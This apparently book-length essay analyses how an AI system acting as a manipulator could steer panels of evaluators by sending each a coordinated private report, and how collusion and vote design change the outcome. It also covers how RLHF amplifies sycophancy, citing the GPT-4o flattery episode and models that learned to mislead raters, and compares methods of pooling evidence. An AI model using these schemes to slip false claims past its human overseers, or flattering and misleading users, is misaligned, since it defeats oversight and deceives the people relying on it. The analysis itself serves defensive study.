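Suppose five evaluators, each with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, decide by majority. If they all see the same report, they all vote the same way, and the manipulator still gets 60% of claims accepted. It can get more accepted by giving each evaluator a private report.

Take 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true. The manipulator handles them as follows:

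| Claims | Number | Evaluators who get a favourable report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 300 | all five | accept |
| False | 500 | three, chosen at random each time | accept |
| False | 200 | none | reject |

Each evaluator gets a favourable report on 300 true claims and on three-fifths of the 500 false ones, which is another 300. After a favourable report, each evaluator puts the probability that the claim is true at exactly 0.5, as in the prosecutor's case, so they accept it. The group accepts 800 claims instead of 600, although no evaluator is easier to persuade than before.

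The manipulator gains by not wasting favourable reports. It can give each evaluator only 300 of them on false claims, or 1,500 in all. With a public report, every false acceptance uses up five. With private reports it uses up only three, the number of votes needed. For n evaluators and a quota of k, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, prove that the highest possible acceptance rate is

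$$\text{prior} \times \frac{n+k}{k}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a prior of 0.3, this gives 75% for a majority of three evaluators, 80% for five and 89% for 101. As the group grows, k approaches half of n and the rate approaches 90%. Under unanimity k equals n, and the rate is 60% for a group of any size, because the manipulator can no longer save reports by leaving people out.

The manipulator's advantage depends on coordinating the reports. Kerman and colleagues also consider a manipulator who sends each of three evaluators an independent report with the same error rates. The acceptance rate is about 58%, slightly lower than with a public report. Independence strongly protects larger groups. With 101 evaluators, the manipulator would get only about 7% of false claims past a majority, compared with 85% if it coordinated the reports.

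*Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) shows that a computer can efficiently find the best private scheme for any quota. The best public scheme is trivial to find when a claim is either true or false. But when there are many possible facts to reveal or hide, the paper proves that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can guarantee even a rough approximation of the best public scheme.

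### Working on the most willing

Evaluators with different priors give the manipulator more to exploit. Suppose the five evaluators have priors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and each has a threshold of 0.5. Their persuasion levels are then 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 and 1.

A public report that wins a majority has to persuade the evaluator with the median prior of 0.3, so at most 43% of false claims pass. With private reports, the manipulator can build a different majority each time. Let π be the share of false claims that pass. Each pass requires three favourable reports, and an evaluator can receive them on no more than a share θ of false claims. The evaluator with a prior of 0.5 can join every majority, so the limit is

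$$0.11 + 0.25 + 0.43 + 0.67 + \pi = 3\pi$$

which gives π of about 0.73. The evaluator with a prior of 0.5 votes for every false claim that passes, the one with 0.4 for 92% of them, and the one with 0.1 for 15%. The same calculation for other quotas gives these figures:

| Quota | False claims accepted, public report | False claims accepted, private reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% |
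| 3 | 43% | 73% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 11% | 11% |

The manipulator relies most on people already inclined to agree, and uses sceptics only to complete a majority. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) finds a similar pattern among voters who personally lose something by supporting an action. When the action is the wrong choice, the voters who lose least by supporting it are the most likely to vote for it.

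### Evaluators who compare notes

In the scheme for five evaluators with equal priors, an unfavourable report proves that the claim is false, because the manipulator never sends one about a true claim. Whenever a false claim passes, two of the five evaluators know it is false, but the other three outvote them.

The manipulator would rarely succeed if the evaluators talked to each other even a little. Suppose each evaluator learns what the manipulator told one randomly chosen colleague. An evaluator with a favourable report then has an even chance of hearing about an unfavourable one and changing their vote. The false claim passes only if none of its three supporters changes their vote, which has a probability of one in eight. The share of false claims that pass falls from 71% to 9%, and every true claim still passes.

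A manipulator who expected leaks would change the scheme. Haghtalab and colleagues calculate how much it would lose by using reports that keep their supporters even if each evaluator sees several leaked ones. In some cases, the number of leaks needed to make private persuasion no more effective than public persuasion grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. This result applies to manipulators who gain more from each extra supporter than from the one before, which doesn't quite describe a manipulator who needs to meet a quota. Still, it suggests that evaluators in a large group can limit a manipulator this way without all talking to each other.

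Partly shared sources give much less protection. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a manipulator who can't contact people individually and has to use channels that many people read. The manipulator can still do everything that private messages allow as long as nobody reads all the channels that someone else reads. Four channels are enough for five evaluators if each reads a different pair, and 13 are enough for 1,000. The proof uses a technique from cryptography in which a message means nothing until someone combines the right pieces. Real evaluators would probably notice that they were reading gibberish, so the result is better evidence that separate news sources don't rule out manipulation than that this attack is likely.

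Organisations that collect verdicts on AI output often keep evaluators apart so that their errors stay independent. This makes sense when the evidence is presented honestly. But if the AI system can choose what each evaluator sees, separation also stops them from discovering that they were shown different things. Showing everyone the same material would remove the advantage of private messages, though all the evidence would then be shared. Alternatively, evaluators could record their verdicts first and then compare what they saw.

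### Evaluators who think about being decisive

The scheme also assumes that evaluators vote for what they personally believe. It can fail if they instead consider when their vote would change the outcome. If the claim is true, all five get favourable reports, so no single vote is decisive. If it is false and about to pass, exactly three people support it, so each of their votes is decisive. An evaluator with a favourable report can therefore change the outcome only when the claim is false, and should vote to reject it.

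Kerman and colleagues show that the manipulator can get around this by persuading one more person than it needs. If four of five evaluators support the manipulator and the quota is three, nobody is ever decisive, so nobody has a reason to depart from their own belief. Persuading the fourth person reduces the manipulator's acceptance rate from 80% to 67.5%. With three evaluators, persuading one extra person means persuading everyone, and the rate falls to the public level of 60%. In a large group, one extra supporter barely lowers the rate, and its limit is still 90%.

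Reasoning about being decisive can even make the outcome worse. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) considers a large election in which voters each have independent information. Without a manipulator, the majority would almost certainly choose correctly, and extra messages that are public or independent wouldn't change that. But a manipulator who sends correlated private messages can produce any outcome, including the wrong answer every time.

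The manipulator nearly always tells every voter the correct answer. On rare occasions it tells most voters nothing useful and a few of them the wrong answer. Voters know the scheme. A voter who receives the message "A" reasons that their vote matters only if the election is close. It would not be close if everyone had received the correct answer, so this must be one of the rare occasions when the message is wrong, and the correct answer must be B. Usually, though, everyone has received the correct answer, and most vote against it because of this reasoning. The wrong answer then wins by too much for any single voter to have changed the result.

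In one numerical example, a group of 11 chooses the manipulator's preferred option with 93% probability, whatever the truth. In another, the manipulation almost always works even though 40% of the 199 voters ignore whether they are decisive. But Heese and Lauermann prove only that this pattern of voting is a Nash equilibrium, not that real people would arrive at it, and only an unusual group would read "A" and confidently conclude B. Kerman and colleagues' simpler scheme seems the more realistic threat, since it only needs evaluators to believe reports that are right half the time.

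Both schemes require evaluators to know the manipulator's rule for sending reports and to trust that it will follow that rule. A manipulator free to break the rule would send a favourable report on every claim, and sound evaluators who knew this would ignore its reports. Castiglioni and colleagues mention reputation as one reason to keep to a scheme. An AI system might have another, since its developer fixes much of its behaviour before it sees any claim, and evaluators can check how its earlier reports turned out. Heese and Lauermann find that their manipulator needs hardly any commitment in a large election, because the messages its scheme requires are nearly always the ones it would want to send anyway.

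### How persuasive AI systems are

Real evaluators don't calculate posteriors, so a manipulator may win votes with a good argument even when its track record doesn't justify belief. Several experiments from 2025 measured how well AI systems do this.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn money by succeeding. People followed the AI's suggestions more often than the human's. They scored about 12 percentage points higher than people who took the quiz alone when the AI argued for right answers, and about 15 points lower when it argued for wrong ones.

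A drop of that size can reverse a group's verdict. If persuasion lowered the accuracy of each of 25 independent evaluators from 0.60 to 0.45, their majority would be right 31% of the time instead of 85%.

Evidence on whether personalisation helps is mixed, but the larger study suggests it adds little. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 people with a human or AI opponent for short debates. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64% of the cases where it and human debaters differed in persuasiveness. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over people. This doesn't show that personalisation made the difference, because the effect without it was uncertain and might also have been substantial.

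*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Personalisation changed people's attitudes by less than one extra percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. This tendency matters for any developer who rewards a system for winning approval, although the study measured political attitudes rather than judgements about whether a claim is true.

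All three experiments used models that developers have since replaced with stronger ones, so today's systems may well be more persuasive. The weak effect of personalisation also offers limited reassurance, because these studies tested whether an argument works better when it suits the listener. The manipulator in the five-evaluator example gains 20 percentage points by choosing who hears a favourable report on which claim, without needing better arguments for anyone. An experiment that measures one person at a time would not detect this.

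### Colluding evaluators

A manipulator who can't persuade enough evaluators might recruit them instead. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes how groups of researchers have done this at academic conferences. They tell each other the titles of their supposedly anonymous submissions, conceal their connections, volunteer to review each other's papers and recommend acceptance. The article doesn't measure how common such rings are.

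Suppose 10% of a large pool of reviewers belong to a ring, and a conference picks three reviewers at random for a ring member's paper. The probability that at least two belong to the ring is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

This understates the damage, because a single colluder can decide the vote when the honest reviewers disagree. If each honest reviewer has a 20% chance of accepting a certain bad paper, an honest panel accepts it by majority 10% of the time. With the ring in the pool, that rises to 19%. Most of the increase comes from panels with one colluder, so an organisation that looked only for panels with a colluding majority would miss most of it.

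Letting reviewers choose what they review helps the ring much more. Suppose the pool has 1,000 reviewers, 100 of them in the ring, and 20 honest reviewers volunteer for the paper. If ten ring members also volunteer and the conference picks three of the 30 at random, the ring has a majority 25% of the time. If all 100 volunteer, it has a majority 93% of the time. Raters on X choose which notes to rate, which is partly why a few hostile accounts can take down a note.

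Picking reviewers entirely at random would prevent this, but many papers would go to people who know nothing about the subject. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes an algorithm that finds the best match between reviewers' expertise and papers while limiting the probability that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. On data from past conferences, it could cap that probability at 50% and keep more than 90% of the match quality possible without a cap.

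A 50% cap is useful against two friends who trade reviews, since each would get the other's paper at most half the time. It does much less against a large ring. If ten members volunteer for one paper, each could stay under the cap with a 30% chance of getting it, and together they could still fill all three reviewer places every time. Jecmen and colleagues also consider limiting how often suspicious pairs review the same paper, which they show is computationally hard in general but manageable in one practical case.

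AI claims may suit random assignment better than research papers do. If any of several hundred evaluators could judge a claim about equally well, a very low cap barely lowers the quality of the judging. But if only five people can follow an argument, randomisation can't protect the verdict, because a manipulator knows whom to approach.

### What unanimity costs

Requiring unanimity is the strongest defence in every example so far in which the manipulator wants a false claim accepted. It removes the advantage of private messages and cuts from 2.8% to 0.1% the chance that a ring of 10% of the evaluators controls a random panel of three.

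*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives another argument for unanimity. It models a politician who designs a public test of a proposal. In one example, three situations are equally likely, and in each a different one of the three voters gains 1.1 from the proposal while the other two lose 1 each. The politician truthfully rules out one situation. The two voters who might still gain now expect to come out slightly ahead, so the proposal always passes under majority rule, although each voter loses 0.3 on average. Under unanimity it would fail. More generally, a higher quota forces the politician to run a more informative test. If voters rank the possible situations in the same order and would agree on the decision if they knew the facts, all of them prefer unanimity to any lower quota.

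The example with different priors shows the same benefit. To someone with a prior of 0.3, a claim that the group accepts unanimously is at least 79% likely to be true, because the manipulator had to satisfy the evaluator with a prior of 0.1. If the group decided by majority and the manipulator used private reports, the figure would be 37%.

But capture also includes suppressing true claims, and unanimity is the easiest quota to exploit for that. A ring that makes up 10% of evaluators can block a claim with one seat on a panel of three, which it gets 27% of the time. Under majority rule it would need two seats, which it would get 2.8% of the time.

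Private messages can do even more damage. Suppose five evaluators each have a prior of 0.7, a claim passes only if all five accept it, and the manipulator wants every claim rejected. When a claim is false, the manipulator sends all five an unfavourable report. When a claim is true, the manipulator sends an unfavourable report to one evaluator chosen at random and favourable reports to the rest. The evaluator with the unfavourable report puts the probability that the claim is true at 0.32 and rejects it. The other four vote to accept the claim because they know it is true, since false claims never get favourable reports. The group therefore rejects every true claim because of a single vote.

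Unanimity also rejects more truths than any other quota when nobody is manipulating, as happened with the five evaluators who each ran their own check. A persuader with full control of the evidence could avoid this by producing a better test, but an honest AI system can't always produce one. Suppose the best available evidence for a surprising truth has a likelihood ratio of 50. An evaluator with a prior of 0.1 would become 85% sure of the claim, while one with a prior of 0.01 would reach only 34%. Under unanimity, a single evaluator with the lower prior would block the claim.

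## What happens when the verdicts train the model

If a group rejects a true claim, an AI system can still make that claim to someone else. But if a developer trains the system on the group's verdicts, the system becomes less likely to give the answers that the group rejects.

### From comparisons to a new model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the link is

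$$P(\text{raters prefer } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

where r is the score, or reward. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to give answers with higher rewards, subject to a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Suppose raters prefer a familiar falsehood to a surprising truth 60 to 40. The reward gap between the two answers is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a known formula for the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty. With a penalty weight of w,

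$$\text{new probability of an answer} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\,r/w}$$

and so, for two answers,

$$\text{new odds of the falsehood} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\,\text{reward gap}/w}$$

If w is 0.1, the odds of the falsehood rise by a factor of about 58. A model that gave the true answer 90% of the time started with odds of 1/9 for the falsehood. Those odds rise to about 6.4, so the model now gives the true answer about 13% of the time.

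| Raters preferring the falsehood | Truth given, w = 1 | Truth given, w = 0.2 | Truth given, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 89% | 86% | 80% |
| 55% | 88% | 77% | 55% |
| 60% | 86% | 54% | 13% |
| 70% | 79% | 12% | 0.2% |

A sound evaluator would move this far after ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 favouring the falsehood. The training has only one 60–40 preference and in effect counts it ten times. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, since it would only measure the 60–40 split more precisely.

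The formula describes an ideal that real training only approximates. The result also depends on how often the model gave the true answer before training. A model that gave it 99.9% of the time would still give it about 95% of the time afterwards. Training is most likely to turn a model away from surprising truths that it was already unsure about.

Some developers skip the last training step and instead have the model draft several answers, then return the one with the highest reward. If a false answer scores higher than the true one by any margin, the system returns the true answer only when every draft is true. With 16 independent drafts, each with a 90% chance of being true, that happens 19% of the time.

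Optimisation can also favour a true answer that raters doubt, if the model sometimes explains it well. Suppose one in ten of the true answers is clear enough that raters prefer it to the falsehood 60 to 40, while they prefer the falsehood to the rest by the same margin. With w at 0.1, the trained model gives a true answer 98% of the time, nearly always a clear one. The result therefore depends heavily on whether raters can recognise a good argument for something they doubt.

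### A hidden Borda count

Raters differ in ways that the reward model has no information about, such as how much they know about the subject. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers:

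$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \ne a} P(\text{raters prefer } a \text{ to } b)$$

where n is the number of answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

With only two answers, the majority's favourite gets the higher reward, but with three, the minority's favourite can get the highest. Suppose 60% of raters rank the familiar falsehood first, the surprising truth second and an evasive answer last. The other 40% know the subject and rank the truth first, the evasive answer second and the falsehood last. The falsehood wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. The truth wins only 40% of its comparisons with the falsehood but all of those with the evasive answer, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward.

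If the evasive answer is replaced with a rewording of the falsehood, which everybody ranks just below the original, the original falsehood's average rises to 80% and the truth's falls to 40%. Nobody has changed their mind about the truth, but changing which answers are compared has reversed the result, much as the central bank's chair reversed the board's conclusion by choosing the questions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the first case, the 60% could claim to prefer the evasive answer to the truth. The truth's average would then drop to 40%, and the falsehood would win. A paid rater has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

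Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers the benefit by 1 unit for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 10 for each of the others. Including it adds 1.2 units per person on average, but it loses 80 to 20, so the chatbot stops mentioning it. Similarly, a specialist who is certain an answer is wrong counts for no more than someone with a faint hunch that it is right.

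Better analysis of the same data can't reliably fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to recover the average benefit. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, since fanatics have them too.

### Do models learn to please their raters?

Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

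The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, on 266 common misconceptions. It usually scored a helpful correction above a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were judging beliefs attributed to other people, not defending their own.

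In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results within a few minutes. Training on a general reward model raised human approval of the story answers by 9.4 percentage points, although correctness hardly changed. People accepted 70% of wrong answers, up from 47%. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness.

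The story result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model never received the story. The language model received such a short extract that it could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases, so in those cases it could earn reward only by sounding right. When they gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

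They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human judging, so the programming result may still hold, although the original code also cut off about 30% of the programming problems. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their result suggests that this incentive does much less harm when both the model and whatever scores it can find the truth. A surprising truth that raters can't check doesn't meet that condition.

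A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found higher approval and worse content. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top rating, while unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements became more common.

### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in late April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

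OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern. It sided with the users, although the smaller group of testers had noticed a real problem. OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem the clicks caused.

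The person who clicks thumbs-up on an answer is usually the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse than ratings by independent people would, because users with a misconception will tend to reward answers that share it. Independent raters would be less likely to share a particular user's misconception, but would offer little protection against one that most people hold.

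Users can also prefer a less accurate assistant when nobody has a strong misconception. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions. The version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions. Yet when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, those who got the accurate one rated it less respectful and less satisfying. Training on those ratings would favor the less accurate assistant.

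### Sycophancy that comes before the ratings

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that raters' verdicts create sycophancy. The study tested three open models after each stage of training. After learning from large amounts of general text and examples of good answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

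Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that models trained only on general text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question. Giving up a correct answer after the user objected was largely absent from those models and appeared in every model that had been trained further. But in one model family, this behaviour was worst before preference training, which then reduced it.

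The preference data themselves contain only a weak pull towards agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three large datasets by how far they agreed with the user:

| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
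| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The researchers call these gaps modest, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But a modest gap can have a large effect under strong optimisation. Among pairs where one answer agreed with the user more than the other, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, almost the same as the 60–40 split in the worked example. In Community Alignment the figure was 52%.

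The choice of raters seems to matter most when the user is wrong. When users made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The projects also gave their raters different tasks, so the choice of raters may not explain the whole difference.

All these figures need some caution. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that researchers usually have another AI model score sycophancy without checking its scores against human judgment. Rewording a user's assertion as a question can also change the result substantially.

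These studies test whether a model gives in to the user it is talking to. But a model could stand up to every user and still give them all the same familiar falsehood, because most raters believed it. None of the studies tracks what happens to surprising truths during training, so the worked example's drop from 90% to 13% is a calculation that nobody has tested directly.

### When the truth stops appearing

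Training a model on verdicts can keep it from correcting a reader's mistaken prior. A reader might give the surprising truth a prior of 0.2 and know that the model used to be right 90% of the time. Before the training, the model would usually have told this reader the truth and raised their belief in it to 0.69. After the training, the model repeats the falsehood 87% of the time. If the reader hears the falsehood and still assumes the model is right 90% of the time, their belief in the truth falls to 0.03. This reader may later become a rater who prefers the falsehood more strongly than before.

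A sound evaluator who understood the training would be less affected. Suppose raters would prefer the familiar answer 60 to 40 whether or not it was true. The trained model would then give that answer 99.8% of the time if it was true and 87% if it was false, so hearing it would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.15. The evaluator's belief in the surprising truth would fall only from 0.20 to 0.18. Hearing the surprising answer would have a likelihood ratio of about 70, but the evaluator would rarely hear it, because the model gives it only 13% of the time even when it is true.

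The developer also loses evidence. Raters usually compare answers that the model has produced. If the developer trains the model again, from its new starting point and with the same preferences, the model will give the true answer 0.3% of the time. Only about one pair of answers in 190 will then contain both the true answer and the false one. Even if raters changed their minds, the next comparisons would show very little sign of it.

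There is little real-world evidence of such a loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined real conversations with ChatGPT models and found that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped after new versions were released. This fits a loop in which models and users reinforce each other's beliefs, but a narrower range of concepts doesn't show that users' beliefs are false, and a new release may also change who uses the system and for what. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that the outcome will depend on conditions such as how many companies supply the models and how similar their answers are. People can get out of the loop if they can still find the truth in a textbook or from a competing model.

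### Training on something better than approval

One response is to reward correct answers instead of popular ones wherever software or later events can show which are correct. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests how much this could help. They took 4,096 drafts from a deliberately sycophantic model and chose the one that a reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time with Claude 2's reward model and about 25% of the time with an ideal one that always scored truthful answers higher.

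Real checks can be much weaker than that ideal. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came entirely from software, which checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests. Training on checkable problems may also do little for other questions, and it apparently doesn't teach a model to contradict a user. Two of the models Yang and colleagues studied went through a final stage of such training, and their sycophancy scores rose in five of six comparisons.

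Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the worked example, if the user believes the falsehood, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the reward gap and leave the model giving the truth 90% of the time. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false, which is easy for old misconceptions but hard when the truth is new and surprising.

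Another approach tracks disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and tested them on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. The ranges widened when the two were mixed, as they should. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred a harmful answer from 25% to 13%, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

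That cautious rule would work badly for surprising truths. Raters disagree about them more than about familiar claims, so using their lowest likely score would suppress them further. A wide range of scores is more useful as a signal to review the question. But The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes research showing that the usual three to five raters per item are too few to capture the spread of opinion, and that more than ten are generally needed. If 60% of raters favor a falsehood, a panel of five will favor it by a lopsided 4–1 or 5–0 about a third of the time.

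Experts could then decide the disputed cases. Wen and colleagues treat the combined judgment of experts working without time limits as close to the truth, but consider it too expensive to use throughout training. Sending experts only the questions on which raters split would cut the cost, though it would miss any falsehood that nearly all the raters believed. Experts also have priors, as the behaviourist referees did, and their judgment helps only if the developer acts on it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would block releases over experts' concerns even when user tests looked good.

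## Combining evidence instead of verdicts

An organisation can lose good evidence by relying on verdicts, whether it uses them to decide which claims to publish or to train a model, as the earlier example of five favourable checks showed. Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes doesn't necessarily help. Suppose five sound evaluators each give a claim a prior of 0.05, and each runs a separate test that favours the claim with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each reaches a posterior of 0.17, so at a threshold of 0.5 they vote 5–0 against the claim, and their average, also 0.17, rejects it too.

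Someone who had seen all five results would multiply their likelihood ratios to get 4⁵, or 1,024, which raises the odds from 1/19 to about 54, a posterior of 0.98. But if all five evaluators had read the same report, with a likelihood ratio of 4, there would be only one piece of evidence, and the correct posterior would still be 0.17. The evaluators' votes and posteriors are the same in both cases, so the organisation has to ask them for more information to tell the cases apart.

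### Asking for the prior as well

An evaluator who reports both a prior and a posterior also reveals how strong their evidence was:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{posterior}/(1-\text{posterior})}{\text{prior}/(1-\text{prior})}$$

As Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, shows, a group can use these ratios without anyone having to explain their evidence, which may be too complicated to describe:

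$$\text{group's posterior odds} = \text{group's prior odds} \times \text{LR}_1 \times \text{LR}_2 \times \dots \times \text{LR}_n$$

The result assumes that everyone updates by Bayes' rule, that the group accepts each person's reading of their own evidence, and that different people's evidence is independent given the truth.

Posteriors alone can be misleading. If two evaluators both reach 0.75 from a prior of 0.1, each has found strong support for the claim, and together they should assign it 0.99. If they both reach 0.75 from a prior of 0.9, each has found evidence against the claim, and together they should assign it 0.5. A group shouldn't adopt a probability just because all its members hold it.

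When priors differ, the group must also choose its own prior, perhaps by averaging its members' priors. This choice matters less when the evidence is strong. With a combined ratio of 1,024, a group prior of 0.05 rises to 0.98 and one of 0.01 rises to 0.91. Misremembered priors can cause larger errors. If the five evaluators recall starting at 0.10 instead of 0.05, each ratio appears to be 1.9 instead of 4, and a group prior of 0.05 rises to only 0.56. Recording priors before anyone runs a test would prevent this.

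Because the group multiplies ratios, a manipulator can distort the result by reporting an extreme one. A sixth evaluator who reported a ratio of 1/1,000 would bring the group's posterior back to about 0.05. If the group capped every ratio at 10 in either direction, the same person could lower the posterior only to 0.84. The cap also stops one manipulator from pushing a claim with a prior of 0.05 past a threshold of 0.5, although two could do it if the honest evaluators' evidence favored neither side.

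### Five conversations with one source

Evidence can look independent when it isn't. Suppose the five evaluators hold separate conversations with the suspect AI system from the earlier example, which is 95% accurate if honest and has a 20% chance of being a manipulator. Each correctly gives its assertion a ratio of 4. But a manipulator would make the same assertion in all five conversations, so even if an honest system's errors were independent, the combined ratio would be

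$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95^5 + 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.05^5 + 0.2} \approx 4.1$$

The group's posterior should be 0.18, not 0.98. Repeating the question almost rules out an honest mistake but gives the evaluators no evidence about whether the system is honest. Asking for priors and posteriors would not reveal the problem, so the organisation also needs to ask where each person's evidence came from. A manipulator has good reason to hide the source, for example by supplying five reports that look like the work of different researchers.

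### Averaging probabilities

Linear pooling averages the evaluators' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling averages their log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that linear pooling often beats more sophisticated methods, but that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real data, perhaps because it gives very low probabilities more influence.

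Averaging probabilities also makes the result depend on when the evidence arrives, as the five people who judged the airliner claim show. Their priors of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 average 0.27. If the group starts from that average and then hears the AI's reply, which has a likelihood ratio of 9, it reaches 0.77. If each person hears the reply first and the group then averages their posteriors, it reaches 0.66. At a threshold of 0.75, whoever controls when the reply arrives can decide the verdict. Dietrich and List (2014) warn about this kind of strategic timing in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. Logarithmic pooling prevents it, giving 0.71 in either order.

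However, logarithmic pooling is much easier to manipulate with an extreme report. If four evaluators say 0.17 and a fifth says 0.999999, linear pooling gives 0.34 and logarithmic pooling gives 0.82. Linear pooling also prevents anyone from changing the result for one question by adding or removing other questions, as the central bank's chair did.

Neither method leads to accepting the claim supported by five separate tests. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains that logarithmic pooling averages the evaluators' evidence. Five tests that each have a ratio of 4 therefore count as one test with a ratio of 4, which is right if everyone read the same report but far too cautious if they didn't.

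### Pushing averages towards the extremes

One response is to push the average probability further from 50%. *Aggregating forecasts* describes a method by Satopää and colleagues that takes the geometric mean of the odds and makes it more extreme by an amount fitted to the data. On real forecasts, the method did better than the mean, the median and logarithmic pooling.

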